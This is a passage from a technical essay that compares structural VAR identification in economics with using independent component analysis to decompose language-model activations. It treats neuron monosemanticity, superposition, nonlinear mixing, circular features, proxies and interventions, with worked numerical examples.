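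When there are too few variables, economists usually add more, such as share prices or surveys of forecasters, which react to news before output does, or a few principal components that summarise a hundred series. The new variables must respond to the existing shocks in new proportions and add fewer shocks than variables. Another method estimates the effects of only one shock. If an outside variable is correlated with that shock alone, its covariances with the residuals are proportional to the shock's column of A, however many other shocks there are. This gives the column's direction but not the shock's value in each quarter. Economists can also write down a complete economic model and compute the most likely shocks, but these estimates have a margin of error that more quarters of data do not remove.

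An interpretability researcher can add variables by combining several layers at the same token, but this may add few useful coordinates because much of the residual stream stays the same from one layer to the next. The neurons in each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) are a better candidate. The MLP maps the residual stream to this wider set of units, passes them through a nonlinear function and adds the result back to the stream. But if the neurons already correspond to features, there may be little left to unmix.

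### The 2026 evidence on neurons

For several years most researchers thought that neurons did not correspond to features. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, although it was the leading explanation for them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, such as features that are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons. This is the square mixing problem, which ICA can solve.

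In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata rejects superposition as the explanation. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (each neuron counts twice, once for positive and once for negative values) have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated responses grew out of one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

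Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch.

Other work supports parts of it more firmly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examined what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John", for John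 the Ripper and for the evangelist. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, measured sparsity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

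In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. The largest Gemma 3 model was sparser than the smallest only in relative terms. The share of neurons needed at each token fell from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

These counts matter for the residual stream, where researchers usually apply ICA and SAEs. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions. Its roughly 1.3 million neurons, about 250 per dimension, all write to that stream. If most of them have distinct functions, the stream must carry far more directions than it has dimensions, so clean neurons would be evidence for superposition there.

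Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because the stream needs compression much more. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even if we had a perfect list of features, unrelated features can appear to be connected because the model writes and reads them through a low-dimensional stream.

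Sparsity may not be enough to recover the neurons' contributions from the stream either. The 286,000 neurons come to about 4,600 per layer, but the rule that 2k must not exceed d allows at most 2,688 in 5,376 dimensions. There are probably fewer features than this count suggests, because several neurons can contribute to one feature and many contributions are weak. Still, an SAE with 40 or 100 active features can describe only the largest part of what a layer writes.

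How well ICA is likely to work therefore depends on which vector it decomposes. The evidence suggests that the residual stream has more features than ICA can return, so some components will be mixtures like s₂ − s₃. Superposition may be mild among the MLP neurons, and ICA can help check this. If each neuron were a separate, independent source, ICA on the neuron activations would return components that each depend almost entirely on one neuron. Components that combined many neurons would be evidence against this, although correlated neurons could also produce them.

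## When the mixing is not linear

Superposition and dependent features make A hard to recover, but the equation x = As still holds. If the activation can instead be any smooth, invertible function of the sources, x = f(s), independence no longer identifies the sources, however non-Gaussian they are.

### Independent variables from any data

Let two features have independent strengths s₁ and s₂, each exponentially distributed with mean 1. Their excess kurtosis is 6, so linear ICA could separate a linear mixture of them easily. Now consider their total and the first feature's share of it:

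$$t=s_1+s_2,\qquad r=\frac{s_1}{s_1+s_2}.$$

The joint density of the strengths is exp(−s₁ − s₂), which depends only on the total. For any given total, s₁ is therefore equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and t, so the share is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the total is. The total and the share are independent, yet each depends on both features. Even their distributions need not give them away, because

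$$s_1'=t-\log(1+t),\qquad s_2'=-\log r$$

are again independent and exponential with mean 1. Strengths of 3 and 1 become about 2.39 and 0.29. Nothing in the distribution of the data favours the original pair.

The share is an instance of a general construction, which Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace to a 1952 result by Darmois. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, extended it to any number of variables. It replaces each variable with its rank among the values it could have taken, given the variables before it:

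$$y_1=P(X_1\le x_1),\qquad y_k=P(X_k\le x_k\mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}).$$

Here X_k is the random variable and x_k is its observed value. If the data have a density, each y_k is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the values of the earlier ones, so the y_k are mutually independent. The procedure is like making vectors perpendicular one at a time, but it removes all dependence, not just correlation.

There are infinitely many such solutions. An analyst can take the variables in another order, apply any invertible linear map to x first, or rearrange the outputs with any volume-preserving map of the unit cube to itself. In two dimensions, for example, the analyst can rotate each point about the centre of the square by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, leaving points near the edges fixed. The points are still uniformly distributed over the square, so their coordinates are still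 independent, and every choice of angles gives a different pair of "sources".

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the construction also works when the true sources are dependent. A sufficiently flexible nonlinear method can always pass an independence test, so passing is no evidence that it found the sources. Passing is informative for a linear method because a linear method can fail the test.

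### What restores identification

One remedy is an observed variable w that changes the distributions of the sources while leaving them independent for each value of w. Suppose the two exponential features have different average strengths in three collections of text: 1 and 1 in collection A, 2 and 1 in B, and 1 and 2 in C. The logarithm of the density ratio between B and A is

$$\log\frac{p_B}{p_A}=\log\frac{\tfrac12 e^{-s_1/2-s_2}}{e^{-s_1-s_2}}=\frac{s_1}{2}-\log 2.$$

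An analyst who sees only x = f(s) gets the same ratio, because f stretches or shrinks both densities by the same factor at each point. The ratio therefore reveals s₁ even when f is unknown, and comparing C with A reveals s₂. A classifier trained to tell the collections apart estimates these ratios from samples.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti sketch the general proof for sources whose log-densities have the form

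$$\log p_w(s_i)=b_i(s_i)+\lambda_i(w)\,q_i(s_i)+\text{constant}.$$

Subtracting the log-density of x at one value of w from the log-density at another again removes the effect of f and leaves a weighted sum of the functions q_i(s_i). If w takes more values than there are dimensions, and the effects of those values vary enough, these sums determine the q_i(s_i) up to a linear transformation. If the sources are also independent over the whole sample, linear ICA can then separate them.

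The method recovers q_i(s_i), not s_i itself. If w changes only the variances of Gaussian sources, q_i(s_i) is the square of s_i, so the sign of each source is lost. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of x and w from shuffled ones. If the source distributions vary enough with w, the classifier's hidden units recover each source up to an invertible function of that source.

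Dependence over time can provide similar information. If s₁ persists from one token to the next and s₂ does not, a high total now predicts a high share for s₁ later. The total and the share are then dependent across time, so they can be ruled out as the true sources. This test requires the true sources to be independent of each other at every lag, and the cross-feature effects reported by Song and colleagues would violate that condition.

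Another option is to restrict f. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that two sources are unique up to a rotation if f preserves angles and some other assumptions hold. But such restrictions can easily be too strong. For example, a smooth f that preserves both angles and lengths must be linear apart from a constant. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) examines classes of functions between these cases and a completely unrestricted f.

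A second measurement of the same sources can also help separate them. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) proves this for pairs of measurements with different random disturbances. The measurements must differ enough, since a copy of the first adds no information.

### Three nonlinear models of an economy

Economists rarely allow f to be completely free. The mildest departure from the linear SVAR lets the impact matrix change with the state of the economy. In Virolainen (2024), *Identification by non-Gaussianity in structural threshold and smooth transition vector autoregressive models*, each regime m, such as calm or uncertain times, has its own impact matrix A_m, and the residual is

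$$u_t=\Big(\sum_m \alpha_{m,t}A_m\Big)s_t.$$

The weights α add up to 1 and depend on past data or on outside variables, so u_t is still a linear mixture of the shocks once the past is known. If the shocks are independent over time and of each other, and at most one is Gaussian, Comon's argument identifies the matrix for each quarter up to the order and signs of its columns.

Each column must also correspond to the same shock in every regime. Suppose the matrices for two regimes are I and 2I. If the shocks have the same distribution, swapping the columns of the second matrix alone doesn't change the distribution of the residuals within either regime. But halfway between the regimes, the original matrices give both residuals a variance of 2.25 and no covariance, while the swapped version gives variances of 1.25 and a covariance of 1. Gradual transitions therefore make it possible to match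 columns across regimes. When the economy jumps between regimes, the columns have to be matched using differences between the shocks' distributions, and their signs using the shocks' skewness.

Virolainen found that the link is often weak in practice. The likelihood tends to have several peaks of nearly equal height, whose estimates are similar but differ in order or sign in the later regimes. The proposed remedy is to add economic knowledge, for example that a supply shock moves output and prices in opposite directions in every regime.

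Duffy and Mavroeidis (2026), in *Identification in (Endogenously) Nonlinear SVARs Is Easier Than You Think*, let the current variables enter nonlinearly:

$$f_0(y_t)=f_1(y_{t-1},\dots,y_{t-p})+s_t.$$

When the mixing is nonlinear, the effect of a shock can depend on its sign or size. Identification requires f₀ to be invertible, the past to have a sufficiently varied influence through f₁, and the shocks to be independent over time with the same smooth distribution in every quarter. Within a quarter, the shocks need only be uncorrelated, and all of them may be Gaussian. Under these conditions, the data determine f₀, f₁ and the shocks up to a rotation, the same ambiguity that remains in a linear SVAR when only the covariance matrix is used.

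Logarithms illustrate how the data can identify f₀. Suppose the logarithm of output equals a prediction from the past plus a shock. The spread of output around its prediction then grows with the level of output when measured in dollars, but stays the same in logarithms. The correct f₀ is the scale on which the past shifts the distribution without changing its shape. If the past had no influence, the data could not distinguish one f₀ from another.

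Linear ICA estimates this missing rotation. Comon's theorem shows that the rotation is determined if the shocks are also independent and at most one is Gaussian. Duffy and Mavroeidis do not assume this, so that economists can use any of the usual restrictions instead. In an application to inflation and the ratio of job vacancies to unemployment, they found significant evidence of nonlinearity with a test that does not depend on the choice of restrictions.

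*A fully nonlinear structural vector autoregressive model identified via independent innovation analysis* (Virolainen, 2026) uses the most general of the three models, y_t = f(past, s_t). Independent innovation analysis, which Morioka, Hälvä and Hyvärinen introduced in 2021, applies the auxiliary-variable idea to shocks. An observed outside variable w_t changes the shocks' distributions, and a classifier learns to distinguish the real sequence of w_t from a shuffled one. This recovers each shock only up to an arbitrary invertible function, so an economist cannot use it to compare a shock with one twice its size.

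Virolainen therefore assumes a particular family of distributions, whose log-densities combine s² with a smoothed version of |s|. For d variables, the outside variable must take at least 2d + 1 values with sufficiently different effects. These assumptions leave one unknown constant per shock. If the distributions also change with w_t according to logistic formulas, then in all but exceptional cases only the order and signs of the shocks remain unknown.

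| | Regimes with smooth transitions | Duffy and Mavroeidis | Fully nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How shocks enter | Linearly, given the past | Added after a nonlinear change of scale | In any smooth, invertible way |
| Shocks within a quarter | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Uncorrelated | Independent, given the outside variable |
| Extra information | Known form of the regime weights | Influence of the past | Outside variable that changes the shock distributions |
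| What remains unknown | Order and signs | A rotation | Order and signs |

In simulations of the fully nonlinear model with two variables, the average correlation between true and estimated shocks was about 0.88 with 500 observations and 0.90 with 2,000. Separate training runs could fit the data almost equally well and still return different shocks. On monthly US data from 1974 to 2026, with an index of economic uncertainty as w_t, the model estimated modest asymmetries. Negative oil-price shocks had stronger effects on industrial production than positive ones.

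The method would be hard to transfer to a language model. With 2,304 dimensions, 2d + 1 is 4,609, and the outside variable would have to account for all the dependence between new features and earlier text. Document type, a natural candidate, would miss most of that dependence. An unknown rescaling of each feature would matter less than it does in economics, because a researcher can still rank tokens by the feature and read the strongest examples.

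### Where language models depart from x = As

The mixing can be linear even though a language model's computation is highly nonlinear. The function f maps features to activations, not text to activations, and a nonlinear computation can produce features that then add up linearly. There are, however, more specific reasons to doubt x = As.

Normalisation layers are the simplest source of nonlinearity. They rescale the residual stream at each token before the next attention layer or MLP uses it, which introduces the common scaling discussed earlier. An analyst can avoid this scaling by decomposing the residual stream before normalisation.

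Features can also interact. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) tested for interactions in a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B by adding two corrections to an SAE with 50,000 features. One was linear in the SAE features, and the other used products of pairs of features. Trained after the SAE, the corrections lowered its reconstruction error by 23.4 percent, but the products made up only 4.5 percent of the total correction.

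In a version that trained everything together, Claflin measured how much the reconstruction disturbed the model's predictions. The linear correction alone reduced the disturbance by 50.9 percent and the products alone by 8.6 percent. Both together reduced it by 51.9 percent, only one percentage point more than the linear correction alone. Claflin also adjusted a component of the correction and found that its effect on the model's word choice depended on formality and emotion jointly (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence, because Claflin had chosen the component from 7,500 for its strong response to those two properties.

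For on-off features, moreover, an interaction can be written as linear mixing with an extra source:

$$x=a\,s_1+b\,s_2+v\,s_1s_2.$$

The product s₁s₂ is an on-off feature with direction v. If s₁ and s₂ are independent and each is active on 1 percent of tokens, the product has a correlation of about 0.10 with each of them. The nonlinear term therefore acts as an extra source that depends on s₁ and s₂, and many such interactions would also add to superposition.

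The best-supported departure from linear mixing is that some features need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no change of coordinates splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They searched for irreducible features using groups of SAE features, and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to compute which day or month comes a given number of steps after another. Positions on the circle between two days behaved like intermediate times.

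*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Individual sparse features respond to particular stretches of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. Attention heads twist the curve as part of the calculation. The researchers checked their account by intervening on the activations.

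*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) looks for such curves more widely. It inserts different values of one concept, such as a temperature or a colour code, into a fixed sentence and applies PCA to the resulting activations. The points form curves, and moving an activation along a curve smoothly changes the model's description of the temperature or colour. This smooth change is stronger evidence than the curves themselves, because a template that varies only one concept is almost bound to give a simple shape. Such a template also shows little about how much of an activation in ordinary text is curved.

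### The month circle

The month circle does not require nonlinear mixing between features. A month at angle θ contributes

$$a\cos\theta+b\sin\theta$$

to the activation, where a and b are fixed directions. This is linear mixing with two sources, cos θ and sin θ. They are uncorrelated if the months are equally common and evenly spaced, but together they depend on a single variable, so they are far from independent.

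Take only the tokens that name a month, and scale the sources to unit variance as s₁ = √2 cos θ and s₂ = √2 sin θ. The average of cos⁴θ over the twelve months is 3/8, and the average of cos²θ sin²θ is 1/8, so

$$E(s_1^4)-3=4\cdot\tfrac38-3=-1.5,\qquad E(s_1^2s_2^2)=4\cdot\tfrac18=0.5.$$

Independence would make the second value 1. With a cross cumulant of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, the excess kurtosis at angle t from the first axis is

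$$-1.5\cos^4t-1.5\sin^4t-3\cos^2t\sin^2t=-1.5\,(\cos^2t+\sin^2t)^2=-1.5.$$

When points are spread evenly around a circle, every direction in its plane is equally non-Gaussian, so ICA cannot identify an axis. Higher moments hardly help. For twelve evenly spaced points, the lowest-order moment that varies with direction is the twelfth, and it varies by only about 0.2 percent above or below its average.

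Most tokens in ordinary text do not name a month, and their activations lie at the centre of the circle. If a fraction p of tokens name a month, the excess kurtosis is 1.5/p − 3 in every direction, and E(s₁²s₂²) is 0.5/p.

| Share of tokens that name a month | Excess kurtosis in every direction | E(s₁²s₂²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 12 | 5 |
| 1% | 147 | 50 |

At 50 percent, both statistics match those of two independent Gaussian variables. At 1 percent, every direction in the plane looks like an excellent candidate feature. ICA would return two perpendicular directions at an angle set by sampling noise. If one pointed towards January, its strongest examples would be January, December and February, with July at the other end, and an annotator might confidently call it "winter against summer". If some months are more common than others, ICA may return the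 same axes each time, but these would reflect how often each month appears in the corpus.

The result is different with only four evenly spaced values. Suppose a model placed the four seasons in order at the corners of a square, and consider only tokens that name a season. One axis parallel to the square's sides would separate winter and spring from summer and autumn, and the other would separate spring and summer from autumn and winter. If the seasons are equally common, so are the four combinations of values on these axes, which makes the two values independent. ICA would find these axes, and their values would pass any independence test, even though the model might use only the position around the square.

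An open curve can also have usable axes. Suppose a position v is uniform between −1 and 1, and the activation traces the parabola (v, v²). The excess kurtosis is −1.2 for v and about −0.86 for v². Absolute kurtosis is largest along v, so ICA can recover the position. The second component increases with distance from the middle, so it depends on the first. For the standardized components s₁ and s₂, E(s₁²s₂²) is about 1.57, whereas it would be 1 if they were independent.

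The statistics of the activations also don't establish whether there is a circle. Twelve separate on-off features, with directions evenly spaced around a plane and only one active at a time, would produce the same points. The circular shape could also come from the correlations between month names described earlier. The interventions by Engels and colleagues are stronger evidence than the shape of the plot because they test whether points between the months have meaningful effects on the rest of the computation.

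### Finding the plane instead of the axes

ICA may still find the plane. Suppose the months appear on 1 percent of tokens, and the other features are independent of them and less heavy-tailed. The plane's excess kurtosis is 147. A direction halfway between the plane and an unrelated feature has only a quarter of that, plus a quarter of the other feature's excess kurtosis. The search is therefore likely to place two components inside the plane. These components would span the same plane in every sample, though their angles within it would vary.

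This reply is right about features that are curved but add linearly to the rest of the activation. It supports a different method, independent subspace analysis, which divides the sources into groups. Sources in different groups must be independent, while those in the same group may depend on each other in any way:

$$x=A_1s^{(1)}+A_2s^{(2)}+\dots+A_Gs^{(G)}.$$

Here s⁽ᵍ⁾ contains the sources in group g, and the columns of A_g span its subspace. Replacing A_g with A_gM and s⁽ᵍ⁾ with M⁻¹s⁽ᵍ⁾, for any invertible M, leaves the data unchanged. The data can therefore determine at most each subspace, not the axes within it. Little is lost if the groups are small. If 768 dimensions consisted of 384 planes, whitening would leave 294,528 unknown angles, and independence between the planes could determine all but 384 of them.

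A simple way to estimate the groups starts from ordinary ICA:

1. Run ICA on several resampled sets of documents.
2. In each run, link components whose E(s_i²s_j²) differs clearly from 1, using the document shuffles described earlier to set the threshold.
3. Check whether the subspaces of the linked components agree between runs, even if the components themselves do not.
4. Plot the activations within each subspace.

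The plot is necessary because an unstable pair can have causes other than a circle. The three independent features in a plane also gave the same kurtosis in every direction and components with dependent squares. Their plot would show three spokes, while the plot of the months would show a ring of twelve points around a dense centre. A Gaussian pair would show a round cloud, but step 2 would not link it. Step 2 would also miss the half-active circle in the table, so pairs that rotate between runs are worth plotting even if step 2 does not link them.

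Dependence between groups is a harder problem. If sport, football and other sports all depend on one another, many components can end up linked in one large group, and the method can't identify anything within it. A researcher could raise the threshold for linking components until the groups are small, but the grouping would then depend on the threshold chosen. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) also aims to find subspaces without labels.

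Each of these subspaces stays the same at every token. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) drops this assumption and models the activations as a collection of regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. This resembles the economists' regimes, with a separate mixing matrix for each kind of text. The model is a mixture of factor analysers, whose factors are Gaussian, so within a region it identifies a subspace but not individual directions. Non-Gaussian factors could identify the directions too, but a researcher would then face Virolainen's problem of matching directions across regions.

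## Information that can take the place of independence

When the checks fail, an analyst can try to identify A using other kinds of information. Economists identified shocks for decades without assuming independence, and some of their methods have counterparts for activations.

| Information | In economics | For activations | Use on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in variance | Calm and volatile periods | Different collections of text | Unclear |
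| Outside measurements | A proxy for one shock | Labels for one property | Common |
| Limits on the candidates | Signs of effects, combined with tests of independence or bounds on kurtosis | Prompt tests, combined with the same statistics | Prompt tests are common, but the combination may be untried |
| Interventions | Rarely possible | Direct changes to activations | Common |
| Paired observations | Rarely available | Texts that differ in a few properties | Sparse shift autoencoders |

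### Changes in variance

Suppose the feature directions are the same in news articles and court opinions, but the features' variances differ. Let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be the covariance matrices of the activations on the news articles and the court opinions. If the features are uncorrelated within each collection, the columns of A are the eigenvectors of Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹, as in the economist's case of two periods. Each eigenvalue is one feature's variance in the court opinions divided by its variance in the news articles.

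For example, let legal vocabulary have the direction (2, 1) and money the direction (1, 2). Both features have a variance of 1 in the news, but in court opinions the variance of legal vocabulary is 4. Then

$$\Sigma_1=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_2=\begin{pmatrix}17&10\\10&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}5&-2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last matrix has eigenvalues 4 and 1, with eigenvectors (2, 1) and (1, 2). The calculation uses only covariances, so it would work even if both features were Gaussian. For a rare on-off feature, the variance is close to the share of tokens where it is on, so the eigenvalue is roughly the feature's frequency in the second collection divided by its frequency in the first.

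Two collections are not enough to test the assumptions, because they supply n(n+1) numbers and the model has as many unknowns (n² entries of A and n variance ratios). A third collection adds n(n+1)/2 numbers but only n unknowns, which makes a test possible. In the test that Montiel Olea and colleagues describe for economic data, the eigenvectors should stay the same over time and only the eigenvalues may change.

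Suppose the third collection is company reports, where the money feature has a variance of 9 and the legal-vocabulary feature a variance of 1. If the two features are uncorrelated in these reports, Σ₃Σ₁⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors as before. If their correlation is 0.5, the eigenvectors turn by about 7 and 5 degrees. An analyst could compare this shift with the shifts between random halves of one collection. A much larger shift would mean either that the features are correlated in at least one collection or that the model uses different directions in different kinds of text.

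The test would not detect the problem with sport and football. Suppose football stays at 5 percent of tokens in both collections while other sports rise from 5 percent in the first to 10 percent in the second. The eigenvectors are then close to a − 0.06b and a + 0.99b, almost the same directions that ICA returns. Adding a third collection would hardly change the result, because "football" and "other sports" are nearly uncorrelated in every collection.

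Features whose variances change by the same factor remain mixed, and with hundreds of features many of these factors would be too close to tell apart, but more collections help. In *Partial Identification of Heteroskedastic Structural VARs*, Lütkepohl, Shang and colleagues (2024) prove that the data determine a shock's column, up to sign, if its sequence of relative variances differs from every other shock's, even when the other columns are not identified. A shock with constant variance meets this condition if the variances of all the others change. Their Bayesian check starts from a prior centred on constant variances, so any evidence of change must come from the data.

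Superposition is still a problem because a d-by-d matrix has at most d linearly independent eigenvectors. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this method on activations.

### Labels as proxies

In economics, a proxy is an outside variable that correlates with only one shock. Its covariances with the residuals give the direction of that shock's column of A. For a monetary policy shock, the proxy might be the movement of interest-rate futures around a central bank's announcement.

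Interpretability researchers use the same method under another name. Let m be a label that equals 1 for a share p of texts and 0 for the rest, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the two groups. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,m)=p(1-p)\,(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

The difference in means, μ₁ − μ₀, is a standard estimate of a feature direction, and the formula shows that it is also a proxy estimate.

A contaminated proxy, one that also correlates with other sources, returns a mixture of their columns:

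$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,m)=\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_j,m).$$

*Beyond Validity* (Huang and Neri, 2026) compares eight common proxies for US monetary policy, which give substantially different estimates of its effects. Two influential proxies gave different signs for the shock in about 44 percent of months between 1979 and 2019.

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, deliberately produced severe contamination. They looked for the direction that distinguishes plural from singular subjects in GPT-2. In their training sentences, 95 percent of plural subjects had a relative clause, compared with 5 percent of singular ones. If both properties are on-off features, the difference in means is the direction for number plus 0.9 times the direction for the clause. The table gives the accuracy of two directions at layer 10 as the link between number and clause changes.

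| Plural subjects with a relative clause | Singular subjects with a relative clause | Difference in means | Shared direction from CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 93.3% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 5% | 95% | 6.0% | 84.5% |

A classifier that responded only to the clause would score 95, 50 and 5 percent, so the difference in means mostly detected the clause. The paper's own method, CARE, learns one direction shared by both kinds of sentence and a perpendicular correction for each kind. It requires labels showing which training sentences have the clause. A researcher with those labels can also choose sentences so that the clause is equally common with singular and plural subjects, which removes this source of contamination.

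Researchers often don't know what contaminates a proxy. Huang and Neri therefore assume only that each proxy's correlation with other shocks is limited relative to its correlation with the shock of interest. They keep every impact matrix that is consistent with these limits and the expected signs of the effects. Proxies with different flaws rule out different matrices, so several poor proxies can be informative together. In their US data, at least one of the proxies had to be contaminated. Researchers could treat several labelled datasets for one property, such as harmfulness, in the same way.

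### Independence as a filter

Drautzburg and Wright (2021), in *Refining Set-Identification in VARs through Independence*, start with all the rotations that give a shock's effects the expected signs, then exclude those whose shocks fail an independence test. If the shocks are Gaussian, the test excludes almost no rotations, and the economist is left with nearly the original set.

With two Laplace sources, such a filter might test the squares of the rotated components. The expected statistic then crosses the 5 percent threshold about 18 degrees from the true axes with 500 observations, and about 8 degrees away with 10,000. Rotations near 90 degrees also survive, because they only swap the sources.

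Drautzburg and Wright ran simulations with 500 observations and intervals meant to contain the true effect 90 percent of the time. When one shock was Gaussian and the other had a heavy-tailed t-distribution, their best filter halved the average width of the intervals. When both shocks had that t-distribution, the gain was small. A method that relied on higher moments alone gave much shorter intervals, but when both shocks were t-distributed, those intervals contained the true effect only about 60 percent of the time.

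Drautzburg and Wright also studied wages and employment in US manufacturing, where a fall in the demand for labour should lower both. The filter left two separate groups of rotations. In the first, wages fell a lot and employment only a little, and in the second it was the reverse. They ruled out the second group by adding an assumption from earlier research, that a 1 percent change in wages changes the supply of labour by at most 1 percent.

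For activations, the filter would suit a pair or small group of components whose rotation is uncertain. A researcher could keep the rotations that pass a set of prompt tests and then exclude any whose components are strongly dependent. But if the features are dependent, the filter may exclude the right rotation.

Andrade, Ferroni and Melosi, in *Higher-order Moment Inequality Restrictions for SVARs* (2025), avoid that risk by requiring only that the shock of interest be sufficiently skewed or heavy-tailed, not that the shocks be independent. In a simulated economy, they looked for a monetary tightening, which should raise interest rates and lower inflation. Some combinations of supply and demand shocks do the same, but they raise output, whereas an actual tightening lowers it. With these sign restrictions alone, output rose in about half of the accepted candidates. The true policy shock had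 an excess kurtosis of 3, and requiring at least 1.8 eliminated all the candidates in which output rose.

On US data from 1965 to 2003, sign restrictions alone left the effect of a monetary tightening on output unclear. When Andrade and colleagues also required the monetary policy shock to have a minimum kurtosis, almost all the positive responses of output disappeared. They had first checked that many existing estimates of monetary policy shocks are heavy-tailed, so the requirement had some outside support.

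Their measure of kurtosis compares the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with the range between the 25th and 75th. This limits the influence of outliers in short samples, but it would miss a feature that is active on 1 percent of tokens, because all the active tokens lie beyond the 97.5th percentile. Requiring a minimum kurtosis also excludes only mixtures that are closer to Gaussian than the features. The sum of the two features with shared quiet periods has heavier tails than either feature, so it would meet any minimum that they meet.

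### Deciding what a component is

Even a perfect estimate of A does not say which column is monetary policy. Lanne and Luoto (2020), in *Identification of Economic Shocks by Inequality Constraints in Bayesian Structural Vector Autoregression*, first estimate the shocks from non-Gaussianity and then ask which of them has the signs that theory predicts. For each shock k they compute a Bayes factor:

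$$B_k=\frac{P(\text{only shock } k \text{ has the predicted signs}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{only shock } k \text{ has the predicted signs})}.$$

If the probability rises from 10 percent under the prior to 60 percent in the posterior, the factor is 6. Values above 3.2 count as substantial evidence here. If two shocks exceed this threshold, one must also exceed the other by that margin. In simulations with two shocks, this rule labelled the supply shock correctly in 86 percent of samples of 250 observations and 98 percent of samples of 500.

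In a model of the oil market, the method labelled all three shocks. In a six-variable model of US monetary policy, two shocks passed, with factors of 6.3 and 4.7. Lanne and Luoto chose the one with 4.7, which explained about 99 percent of the uncertainty in one-month forecasts of the central bank's interest rate. The other shock mainly moved bank reserves, as a change in the demand for money would. When they required the signs to hold for six months, the evidence favoured this money-demand shock by 7.4 to 1. Adding more predictions of the same kind did not help, because both shocks satisfied them and differed instead in their effects on other variables.

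The counterpart for a language model is to write the prompt tests before looking at any component. Liu and Han's annotators worked in the opposite order. Each test could be a pair of sentences, one with the property and one without, and a component passes if it scores higher on the first. Because there are so many components, a few tests are not enough. If the scores were random, 72 of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 components would pass five tests and about two would pass ten, but it is unlikely that any would pass twenty. The researcher could then refit ICA on resampled documents and count how often exactly one component passes.

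### Interventions

A researcher can change an activation and run the rest of the model, whereas macroeconomists can't raise interest rates at random to see what happens. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that activations may correlate with a model's refusals only because an earlier layer represents some other concept that affects both. Changing the activations tests whether they influence the refusals. The paper also notes that such experiments are expensive because they take many runs and people have to label the outputs.

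Interventions can separate explanations that fit the activations equally well, such as the two descriptions in the sport example. Suppose a researcher subtracts a from a football text's activation, a + b, which leaves b. If later layers use a general sport feature and a football feature, sport falls from 1 to 0 and football stays at 1. If they use separate features for football and other sports, football stays at 1 and "other sports" falls from 0 to −1, which would not affect neurons that don't respond to negative values. The model should then stop treating the text as being about sport in the first case but not in the second.

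A successful intervention does not make a direction unique, however. If g is some measured behaviour, such as the log-probability of a refusal, a small push εv changes it by about

$$\varepsilon\,\nabla g(x)^\top v.$$

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods of editing activations do not address whether their directions are unique. Every direction with the same inner product with the gradient has the same effect, so one behaviour in one context gives only one equation for the 2,304 entries of v. Testing more behaviours in more contexts adds equations.

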